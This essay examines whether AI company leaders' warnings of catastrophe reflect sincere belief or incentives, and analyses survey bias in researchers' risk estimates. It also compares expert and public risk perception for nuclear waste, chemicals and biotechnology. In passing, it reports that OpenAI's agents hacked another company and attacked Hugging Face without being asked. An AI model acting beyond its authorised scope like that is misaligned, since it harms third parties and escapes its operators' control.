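Some people in the industry don't take builders' warnings at face value. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called AI leaders "irresponsible" for spreading doomsday stories and said they must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Voicing concern might make builders' products look powerful, help bring in rules that suit them, attract staff or raise their standing among peers.

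People can benefit from giving a warning and still believe it. A company that sells flood barriers profits from warning about floods, and its engineers may understand floods better than anyone. The profit can still affect what they say. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 25% could honestly quote either number, and a reward for alarm makes the higher one more tempting. Over time, the reward may also change what they believe, because people look less carefully for flaws in views that benefit them.

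Some testimony suggests that the concern is sincere. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 essay in Obsolete, quotes an employee of a leading lab who was asked whether the main AI founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee had discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This is only one anonymous insider's impression, and a belief can be genuine even if incentives helped to form it.

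### Making AI look powerful

A technology that could end the world must be very powerful, and people pay for powerful technology. Andrew Ng writes in The Batch that a few entrepreneurs have used this reasoning to interest investors, and that raising fears is also an inexpensive way to get people talking about a company. The company that issues the warning gains most, but everyone who sells similar products benefits too.

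In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel (2021) coined "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the hype around a technology and exaggerates it. A critic who warns that online advertising can control people's minds, for example, has accepted the advertisers' own claim that their methods work. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI. The head of an AI company who gives such a warning supplies both the hype and the criticism.

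In April 2026 the BBC examined this charge in "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". The critics it featured included Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Bender sees the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She also thinks the warnings distract people from harm the companies are already doing to workers and the environment.

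Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that the alarming stories in AI system cards may be "the best advertising money can't buy". System cards look like the side-effect warnings that drug companies have to give, but labs publish them voluntarily. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and help that people had given it.

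Bender's phrase fits claims about AI's abilities less well than it once did. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, and OpenAI's agents hacked another company without being asked. The phrase applies better to claims that people will permanently lose control of AI, for which the evidence is still indirect.

If labs warned mainly to advertise, we would expect their warnings to come with displays of ability, and they often do. Amodei published his proposals for AI legislation on 30 November 2026. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. A company would also have disclosed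 this if it sincerely feared its models, so the timing fits either motive.

Warnings of extinction are an odd way to advertise, however. A bank choosing an AI supplier wants a model that is powerful and under control, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has said that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. Ng responds that a company can present itself as a saviour by calling its rivals' products dangerous and its own safe. That could describe some of Anthropic's publicity, but Hubinger's remark undermines that message.

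The warnings have also been poorly received. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that even officials and lawmakers who favour AI want its leaders to stop talking about catastrophe. Republican senator John Curtis said the leaders were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI to the public, and a recent poll found that most Americans thought AI was bad for society. Warnings of catastrophe may have been better publicity in 2023, when few people had heard of the labs, than they were by late 2026.

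### Winning favourable rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. A safety law can favour large companies even if it never mentions them, because many of its costs are the same for companies of any size. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that takes in $40 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $100 million. The lab might willingly pay that amount if the law would drive the start-up out of the market.

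The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which compares the campaign for AI regulation to the campaign for alcohol prohibition in the United States. Prohibition was supported by "Baptists", who sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and by "bootleggers", who wanted a ban because they sold illegal alcohol. In AI, he thinks, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear extinction, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a cartel of government-approved suppliers. He expects the bootleggers to win, even if the Baptists are right about the danger. His argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone lying about the risk.

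Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers supported as a way to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, but that doesn't show the law made them grow. He also counts people whose universities or think tanks pay them to criticise AI as probable bootleggers. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links meant to support this and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern. Andreessen has a stake too, since his firm invests in start-ups that might have to pay to comply with new rules.

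Ng accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, especially developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such models threaten labs that charge for access to their own. He adds that rules can also enrich people who sell compliance services. Amodei's June 2026 proposals, for example, would require outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would create work for evaluators. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

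David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made that charge most persistently. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the two companies in September that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would replace companies' ordinary liability for harmful products.

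The charge that a coordinated slowdown would work like a cartel has some economic logic. If all the leading labs slow down together, each can sell its existing models for longer and spend less on training the next one. A lab could therefore want such an agreement whether it fears a catastrophe or only wants more profit.

When Amodei published his November proposals, Sacks called them "regulatory capture" and argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs but developers of small custom models could not. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he was objecting to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the number of basic calculations used to train a model. Leading models use about 10²⁷, so the rules would reach models trained with a hundredth as much computing. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more companies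 each year. Sacks had made the same complaint in October about a bill Anthropic had drafted, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies".

Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, in a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Amodei also wanted stricter tests for the most capable models than for less capable ones, and a slowdown that applied only to the leading labs. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how well such exemptions protect them.

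In the example above, an exemption like SB 53's would spare the start-up entirely, though a company just over the line would still pay 4% of its revenue. A rule that delays new models could meanwhile cost the large lab far more than paperwork does. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, a 75-day delay costs about

$10 billion × 75/365 ≈ $2 billion,

or a hundred times the cost of compliance. The loss would be smaller if every rival had to wait as well, but challengers who didn't have to wait could use the time to catch up. A cartel would not want that.

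The low threshold is harder to reconcile with Amodei's account. It could still have an honest purpose because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The charge of capture would be much weaker if Anthropic supported a threshold near 10²⁷ or paid smaller developers' testing costs.

Regulatory capture also doesn't explain why builders talk about extinction. Amodei's June proposals covered hacking and biological weapons as well as loss of control, and the fear of hackers alone could justify much compulsory testing. Talk of extinction encourages people who want much harsher rules. After the warnings from Anthropic staff in September, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers", Axios reported.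 A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would take a large risk by helping him.

In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules, and Anthropic was ambivalent about it. This is evidence against the idea that big labs want costly regulation to keep out competitors, unless they expected Congress to pass rules they liked better.

### Attracting worried researchers

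Few people have much experience in alignment research, and many who have it think AI could be catastrophic. They may not want to work for someone who dismisses the risk. A company leader who shares their worry can therefore hire people a rival can't, perhaps at lower pay.

The best evidence that voicing concern helps a company is the recruitment example Amodei uses to explain his "race to the top". He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. A reputation for caution therefore helps Anthropic compete, regardless of its effect on the rest of the industry. But Amodei was describing practices, and alarming statements alone might not attract the same people.

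Known moves between labs fit this pattern but are too few to establish it. Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's staff supplied almost half of the early signatures on the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, far more than the staff of Google, a much larger company. Anthropic clearly employs many people who care about the issue, but the letter can't show whether they came because of its leaders' warnings or for the research, the pay or their friends.

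Warnings may also put off applicants who are not worried. In an earlier example, a lab that presented itself as unusually careful hired 50 of 500 worried engineers and 95 of 9,500 others. Suppose that without the warnings it would have hired 1.5% of each group, or about 8 worried engineers and 142 others. With the warnings, the lab hires 145 people instead of 150, but more than six times as many of them are worried. A lab building a strong alignment team might welcome that trade. A company that mostly needs people to run data centres or sell software would gain little.

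Worried employees also make demands. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest after only four months. A leader who faked concern to attract such people would be hiring the staff most likely to notice and say so publicly, so recruiting gives leaders a reason to act on concern as well as voice it.

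Obsolete's essay questions whether labs still need to appeal to fear to attract engineers, if they ever did. That doubt is probably right for engineers in general, who have many other reasons to join a successful AI company. The argument is less convincing for safety researchers, who can choose between several labs that all pay well.

### Earning status

Unlike the other benefits, status goes to the person who speaks, sometimes to the employer's detriment. Andreessen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regret over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." An engineer who says "I may have helped to end the world" is also claiming to have done something of historic importance. Among people who worry about AI, the confession can also show moral seriousness.

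Voicing concern can also bring attention. Coxon was a junior employee, and Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years, yet Axios reported that his warning drew 142 million views on X alone within about a day and a half. Someone who saw that response might reasonably conclude that raising the alarm is a quick way to gain influence, although Coxon had to give up his job.

If people raised their estimates to gain status, they should give higher figures to audiences that reward alarm than they give in private. Geoffrey Hinton does the reverse, since the figure he usually gives the public is far below the one he reaches on his own. The typical AI author gave 5% in a survey, where a high answer would have earned no status. Safety leaders gave a much higher median, but this doesn't show that status inflated their answers, because they probably held different beliefs to begin with.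 A better test would be to ask the same people for one figure to publish under their names and another in confidence.

Dismissing the risk can earn status too. Among researchers who think that talk of machines taking over is nonsense, a scornful remark marks the speaker as hard-headed and knowledgeable about how the systems work. Yann LeCun recommended Vinsel's essay to his followers as an "excellent paper" and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" (LeCun, 2023). Huang appeals to the same standard when he says that predictions of extinction are not based on science, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026).

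The desire for status can raise or lower a person's estimate of catastrophic risk, depending on whose respect they want. This might help explain why public estimates differ so much, since people at each extreme have an audience that approves. It can't explain how someone came to care about one audience's approval rather than the other's.

### Why the largest companies sound calmer

Obsolete reviewed the public statements of the heads of the largest technology companies and found that most played down the risk from AI or avoided the subject. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only current leader of such a company who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. If frightening people were simply good for the AI business, we would expect more of these leaders to do it.

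| Leader | Company | Year | Public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 2023 | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | 2018 | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon | 2024 | Praised AI's benefits to shareholders without mentioning extinction |
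| Tim Cook | Apple | 2023 | Called for regulation but didn't answer a question about extinction |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 2023 | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" |

There are exceptions. Sundar Pichai of Google has said that humanity could lose control of the technology, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Some of these positions are old, but Huang has become firmer. In August 2026 he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and a few weeks later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

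Defenders of the commercial explanation can reply that specialist labs earn their money differently from Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own models, so a free model of similar quality takes customers away from them. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, and both can profit no matter who made the model. If a customer spends $60 on a model and $40 on the computing to run it, a free model would let them spend all $100 on computing. This gives Microsoft's Nadella and Nvidia's Huang one commercial reason to support downloadable models, as they both did in a letter described in Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*. Rules that restricted such models would help the specialist labs and hurt Nvidia.

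This reply explains the companies' disagreement over downloadable models quite well, but individual estimates of catastrophe poorly. Amodei and Benjamin Mann both co-founded Anthropic, so they have much the same commercial interests, yet Mann's estimate is lower. Altman has as much reason as Amodei to want rules that suit a specialist lab, but he gives no number.

The difference between the companies may also come from who started them. The founders of the specialist labs expected AI to be extremely beneficial or extremely dangerous long before they had a model to sell. Obsolete's essay argues that Altman and Amodei began to sound more cheerful as their companies grew and had to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators. If that is right, commercial pressure has made some builders sound less worried than they otherwise would.

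Zuckerberg seems to have thought from early on that fear of AI was bad for business. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz that the essay cites, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought along several Facebook researchers, including LeCun. He didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.

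## Whether the public sees only the builders who warn

Incentives affect what builders are willing to say, and the public hears from only some builders. Engineers who aren't worried about AI seldom make headlines, and some who are worried may be afraid to say so. The impression that many builders are alarmed may therefore depend partly on who answers surveys, how the questions are worded, whom journalists quote and which posts spread.

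### Who answers the surveys

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is the main evidence that concern extends beyond a few famous people. Grace and colleagues wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). The results could therefore suffer from nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

Self-selection can have a very large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of one of the survey's questions before a discussion of AI risk. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI authors. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, but the slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys may also have contributed to the gap.

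Critics suspected a milder version of this problem in the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she hadn't responded because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She thought such surveys might attract junior people and those keen to be heard. She noted that the organisers had left out conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

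AI Impacts replied that it had tried hard to reach people with no interest in the subject. It paid respondents $50 each, sent several reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. It also argued that spending about $100,000 to reduce bias would make little sense if its funders wanted a biased result.

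Mitchell was right that junior people were overrepresented among respondents. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those in industry were 61% as likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in a 2019 survey, whose respondents had less-cited work and were more often academics than the people who didn't respond.

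These gaps bias the result only if the missing groups hold different views. In the 2023 survey, industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. People who had studied in Asia gave a higher median of 10%. Researchers in Asia were also slightly less likely to respond, so correcting for region would raise the overall estimate a little.

### How large the bias could be

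Comparing jobs and citations can't show whether worry itself made people more likely to respond. Suppose that 45% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, about the middle of the survey's results, and call them worried. If worried researchers were *r* times as likely to respond as the others, their odds in the whole population are

(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ÷ *r*.

For *r* = 2 the odds are 0.41 to 1, so the true share of worried researchers is 0.41 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 29%. The table also shows how many people in each group must have responded for the overall response rate to be 15%.

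| Worried researchers' likelihood of responding, compared with others | True share worried | Response rate among the worried | Response rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 45% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.2 times | 41% | 17% | 14% |
| 2 times | 29% | 23% | 12% |
| 5 times | 14% | 48% | 10% |

Nobody has measured how much more likely worried researchers were to respond than the others, but a factor of five is hard to believe. It would mean that almost half of all worried researchers responded to an invitation that didn't mention risk, while fewer than one in ten of the others did.

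AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the survey answered nothing. Even if all of them would have given a figure below 10%, counting them would lower the share who gave at least 10% only modestly, from 45% to about 38% (0.45 × 0.85).

AI Impacts also invited non-respondents to its 2024 survey to say why they had declined. Only 12 did, and two mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as calls to slow AI down. This tiny, informal poll suggests that about 10% of non-respondents could have declined for this reason, though AI Impacts thinks that unlikely. Even if 10% did, and all of them would have given low estimates while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share would be about 41%, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 1.2.

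Enthusiasts for AI safety can't account for much of the result either. Only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them were worried, removing them would leave

(45 − 10.3) ÷ (100 − 10.3) ≈ 39%.

People who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample, 5%, while those who had thought about it a lot gave 9%. (A table in the preprint shows a much wider gap, but its figures conflict with other medians reported for the same groups.) Some bias towards worried people is therefore plausible, and a ratio of 2 is possible. Even then, more than a quarter of AI authors would put the risk at 10% or more. AI Impacts suggests a good way to test for bias by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the reluctant ones answer differently.

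### How the wording changes the answer

The survey's results also depend on its questions. Of the three extinction questions, one set a limit of 100 years, one named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, and one did neither. For the fourth question, about long-run outcomes, respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task.

Dietterich objected to that assumption because not every researcher accepts that such machines will exist. Anyone who quotes the result without the condition overstates it. But the assumption doesn't seem to have made respondents more alarmed. The question that contained it had the lowest mean answer of the four, perhaps because dividing 100% among several outcomes reminded people of the good ones.

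Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. AI Impacts accepts that many respondents may have been thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction. The figures are better evidence that researchers take some terrible outcome seriously than that they expect a particular one.

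The format of the answer can matter even more. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages.

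AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. This is a fair point about researchers, who are used to numbers. But it doesn't show how far their estimates would fall if they saw the same examples, and AI Impacts hasn't reported testing this on them.

Open questions about worries give very different results from questions about the probability of extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk. Respondents to a probability question only have to judge a risk already described to them, whereas respondents to an open question name extinction only if they think of it unprompted and rank it above every other worry.

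AI Impacts' respondents had similar worries. When the survey asked how much concern 11 AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% said "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. The same researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction. The two surveys probably differ more because they asked different questions than because they reached different people.

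O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is no less prone to nonresponse bias. They invited 99,516 people, offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4.3%. The survey also provides little evidence about frontier labs, since 77% of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

### Whom journalists quote and which posts spread

Survey researchers at least try to reach people who have nothing dramatic to report. Journalists have more reason to write about an engineer who thinks her company's product may kill everyone than about one who thinks it is safe, especially if her colleagues agree with her. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that others had left AI labs with similar warnings, but that this time key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning.

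Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine experts who had raised the alarm within 72 hours of that resignation. The list shows that serious concern exists inside several labs, but not how common it is. If a lab employs 4,000 people, a reporter can easily find nine alarmed employees to quote, whether there are 200 of them or 2,000.

A headline can also make individual views sound more definite than they are. In Zeteo's title, experts warn that AI "could kill us all very soon". But one of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know what probability he would give literal extinction, though he called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

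Wolfe's post had about 506,000 views when Zeteo published its list. Evan Hubinger's post, which put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, had 40.2 million, about 80 times as many. A post that gives a definite number probably reaches more people than one that admits uncertainty, but comparing these two can't prove it, because Hubinger leads a safety team at Anthropic, posted earlier and was replying directly to the resignation that had started the discussion. View counts also include people who were appalled or amused by a post, not just those who agreed with it.

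Reassuring headlines can overstate the evidence too. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team behind the University College London survey answers, "Our survey suggests not". The survey found that existential risk was rarely researchers' greatest worry, which doesn't show that they weren't concerned about it. Reporters also quote people who dismiss the danger, especially famous ones such as Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun. The typical AI author, who puts the risk at 5% and worries more about misinformation, is harder to fit into either an alarming or a reassuring story.

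### What keeps worried builders quiet

Other pressures hide concern. Lab staff usually have to keep technical information confidential, and some have signed non-disparagement terms, which forbid them to criticise the company. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept such terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

Confidentiality hides people's reasons more than their estimates. An employee can usually state a personal p(doom) without revealing a trade secret, as Hubinger did, but may not be able to describe the unreleased model or failed test behind it. Outsiders then hear an alarming number with little evidence, which makes it easier to dismiss.

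Builders may also speak more calmly in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation began the September debate, said many executives and senior researchers phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, described his view as common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June 2026, said many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Zeteo asked why they had all taken so long to speak up.

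Their testimony has its own selection problem, because people mostly know how their close colleagues feel. Turner worked on preventing such a catastrophe, so his colleagues were probably more worried than the average engineer. Still, three people with experience of three different labs gave similar accounts, and Hubinger's public reply to Coxon also said that "we" at Anthropic held this belief.

Some builders stay silent for reasons other than fear of their employer. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work safe. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) recalls suppressing his own concern and playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe he could go on with work he loved. If surveyed in those years, he would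 have honestly said he was not worried.

Fear of dismissal became more plausible in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few further details.

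The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the organisation it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

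Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even by someone with admirable aims. But the dismissals could discourage others whichever account is right. The three feared that what OpenAI said about their case had already weakened its culture of open disagreement. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three were dismissed for may avoid talking to outside evaluators at all, even when the company would have allowed it.

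The case is weaker evidence that staff hide their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because the dispute concerned sensitive information and none of the three said that OpenAI had fired them for stating a p(doom). The case probably makes staff more careful about sharing evidence, though some may avoid the whole subject.

### When worried staff leave

On 8 October, the day before ABC News reported OpenAI's defence of the dismissals, Bengio called on staff who prioritise safety to leave frontier labs. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought the companies' safety work wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their aim of releasing the next model. He was also recruiting, since he asked staff to consider joining groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

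If many people follow his advice, later surveys of lab staff could show less worry even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. If 100 of the worried ones leave, the share falls from 30% to

200 ÷ 900 ≈ 22%.

If the lab replaces them with 100 people of whom only 10 are worried, the share falls to 21%. Someone comparing the surveys might conclude that new evidence had reassured insiders.

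Meanwhile the public might hear more alarm, because former employees can often speak more freely. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for a job at METR shortly before Bengio's appeal, so a survey of current Anthropic staff would no longer include him. He then warned in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any human.

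The strength of this effect depends on who listens to Bengio. Some very worried people will stay because they think they can do more good inside, and some who leave may object to one company's conduct without giving a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Researchers could avoid the problem by surveying the same people every year, wherever they work, and reporting results for current and former staff separately.

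### Which way the filters lean

News coverage probably exaggerates how alarmed academic authors are, because it gives most space to the few who warn loudly. The probability surveys may also exaggerate it slightly. Readers will underestimate how many researchers consider extinction possible if they judge by answers to open questions about people's greatest worry.

The distortion is probably largest for other lab staff. Frightened employees have more reason to post than calm ones, and industry researchers were among the least likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. Some silent staff are surely worried too, but we can't tell how many from a handful of viral posts. Most people at frontier labs may fear extinction, but neither the surveys nor the posts establish that.

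Safety researchers' high estimates don't depend on media attention, since leaders in the field also gave a median of 25% in the 2026 summit survey. For this group, confidentiality and fear of dismissal probably hide more than publicity exaggerates, especially about the evidence behind their estimates. Departures could make those who remain look calmer than the profession as a whole.

Selective visibility explains company leaders' warnings least well. There are only a few leaders, and reporters cover nearly everything they say about risk, so Dario Amodei's 25% estimate wasn't picked from hundreds of calmer ones. If Coxon is right about how executives talk in private, they are more likely to understate their concern in public than to exaggerate it.

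## Do the makers of other technologies judge them safe?

AI builders' high estimates of catastrophic risk are puzzling only if the makers of other technologies usually consider those technologies safe. So far, the case for expecting this has rested mostly on the psychometric paradigm's studies of lay people. Surveys of scientists and engineers test it more directly, although many respondents study a technology rather than build it.

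### Nuclear waste, chemicals and gene technology

One of the largest comparisons, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991), surveyed five groups in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. The scientists belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and worked in fields from physics to medicine. The table gives the share of each group who saw "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk" at each stage.

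| Group | People | Producing nuclear energy | Temporary storage of waste | Transport | Permanent storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 1,011 | 26% | 31% | 28% | 25% |
| State legislators | 98 | 28% | 36% | 27% | 27% |
| Business association members | 821 | 29% | 36% | 37% | 35% |
| General public | 1,098 | 52% | 59% | 65% | 56% |
| Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group | 947 | 69% | 67% | 71% | 69% |

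The scientists were about half as likely as the public to see serious risk. But legislators and business people were only slightly more likely than the scientists to see it, and most of them presumably had no scientific training. Low estimates can evidently also be associated with things other than expertise, such as political outlook or trust in institutions.

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), which appears to use the same sample of 1,011, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The people who design reactors mostly come from the fields that saw less risk, while life scientists are more likely to study what radiation does to the body. AI has a similar division between engineers who make models more capable and safety researchers who study how those models fail.

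Surveys show that toxicologists, who study poisons, see much less risk than the public does. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, compared 150 toxicologists with 1,506 members of the public. The public was more likely than the toxicologists to label 36 of 38 items "high risk".

Toxicologists are calm about chemicals partly because they know that harm depends on dose. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 American toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, for *Intuitive Toxicology*. The toxicologists paid much more attention to dose, while the lay people tended to think that even a small exposure to a carcinogen would almost certainly cause harm. AI's builders have no equally well-tested principle that would reassure outsiders who understood it.

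Gene technology also fits the usual pattern. *Expert and public perception of risk from biotechnology* (Savadori, Rumiati and colleagues, 2004) found that the public considered every application riskier than experts did. Experts also thought the applications more useful, as the affect heuristic would predict. Both groups considered food applications riskier than medical ones.

### How an employer affects the answer

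Few of these surveys separate people who make a product from people who only study it, but the toxicologist surveys come close because they record each person's employer. One question was whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain to cause cancer in humans. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed, including those in a British survey reported in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996).

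| Country | Toxicologists | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. Industry toxicologists became less confident only when the question described a test that had found cancer. In Canada, their agreement fell by 26 percentage points between the general question and the one about cancer, compared with 13 points among academics. This could be because they look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. They might also have good reasons to doubt such results, since animals in these tests often receive far larger doses than people do.

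An employer's interests can't explain the whole difference. British academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in workplace chemicals and prescription drugs, but also in alcohol and suntanning. A chemical company has little reason to defend suntanning. Perhaps people who worry less about hazards in general are more willing to work in industry.

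Sex explains only a little of the gap. Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards as riskier than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the academics but only 22.9% of the industry toxicologists. If women were 20 points more likely than men to call a hazard moderate or high, the different mix would produce a gap of

(0.381 − 0.229) × 20 ≈ 3 points.

That is far less than 15. But academics also spent more time on research, and industry toxicologists had more experience testing products, so Slovic and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

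The closest comparison to the heads of AI companies comes from a much smaller study, *Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998), which surveyed 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company. The managers judged most chemical risks to be quite small, lower than British toxicologists as a whole did and far lower than members of the Canadian public. Their views were closer to those of toxicologists in industry and government than to those of academics. Nineteen managers at one company can't represent a whole industry, but their answers fit the expectation that business leaders will defend their products.

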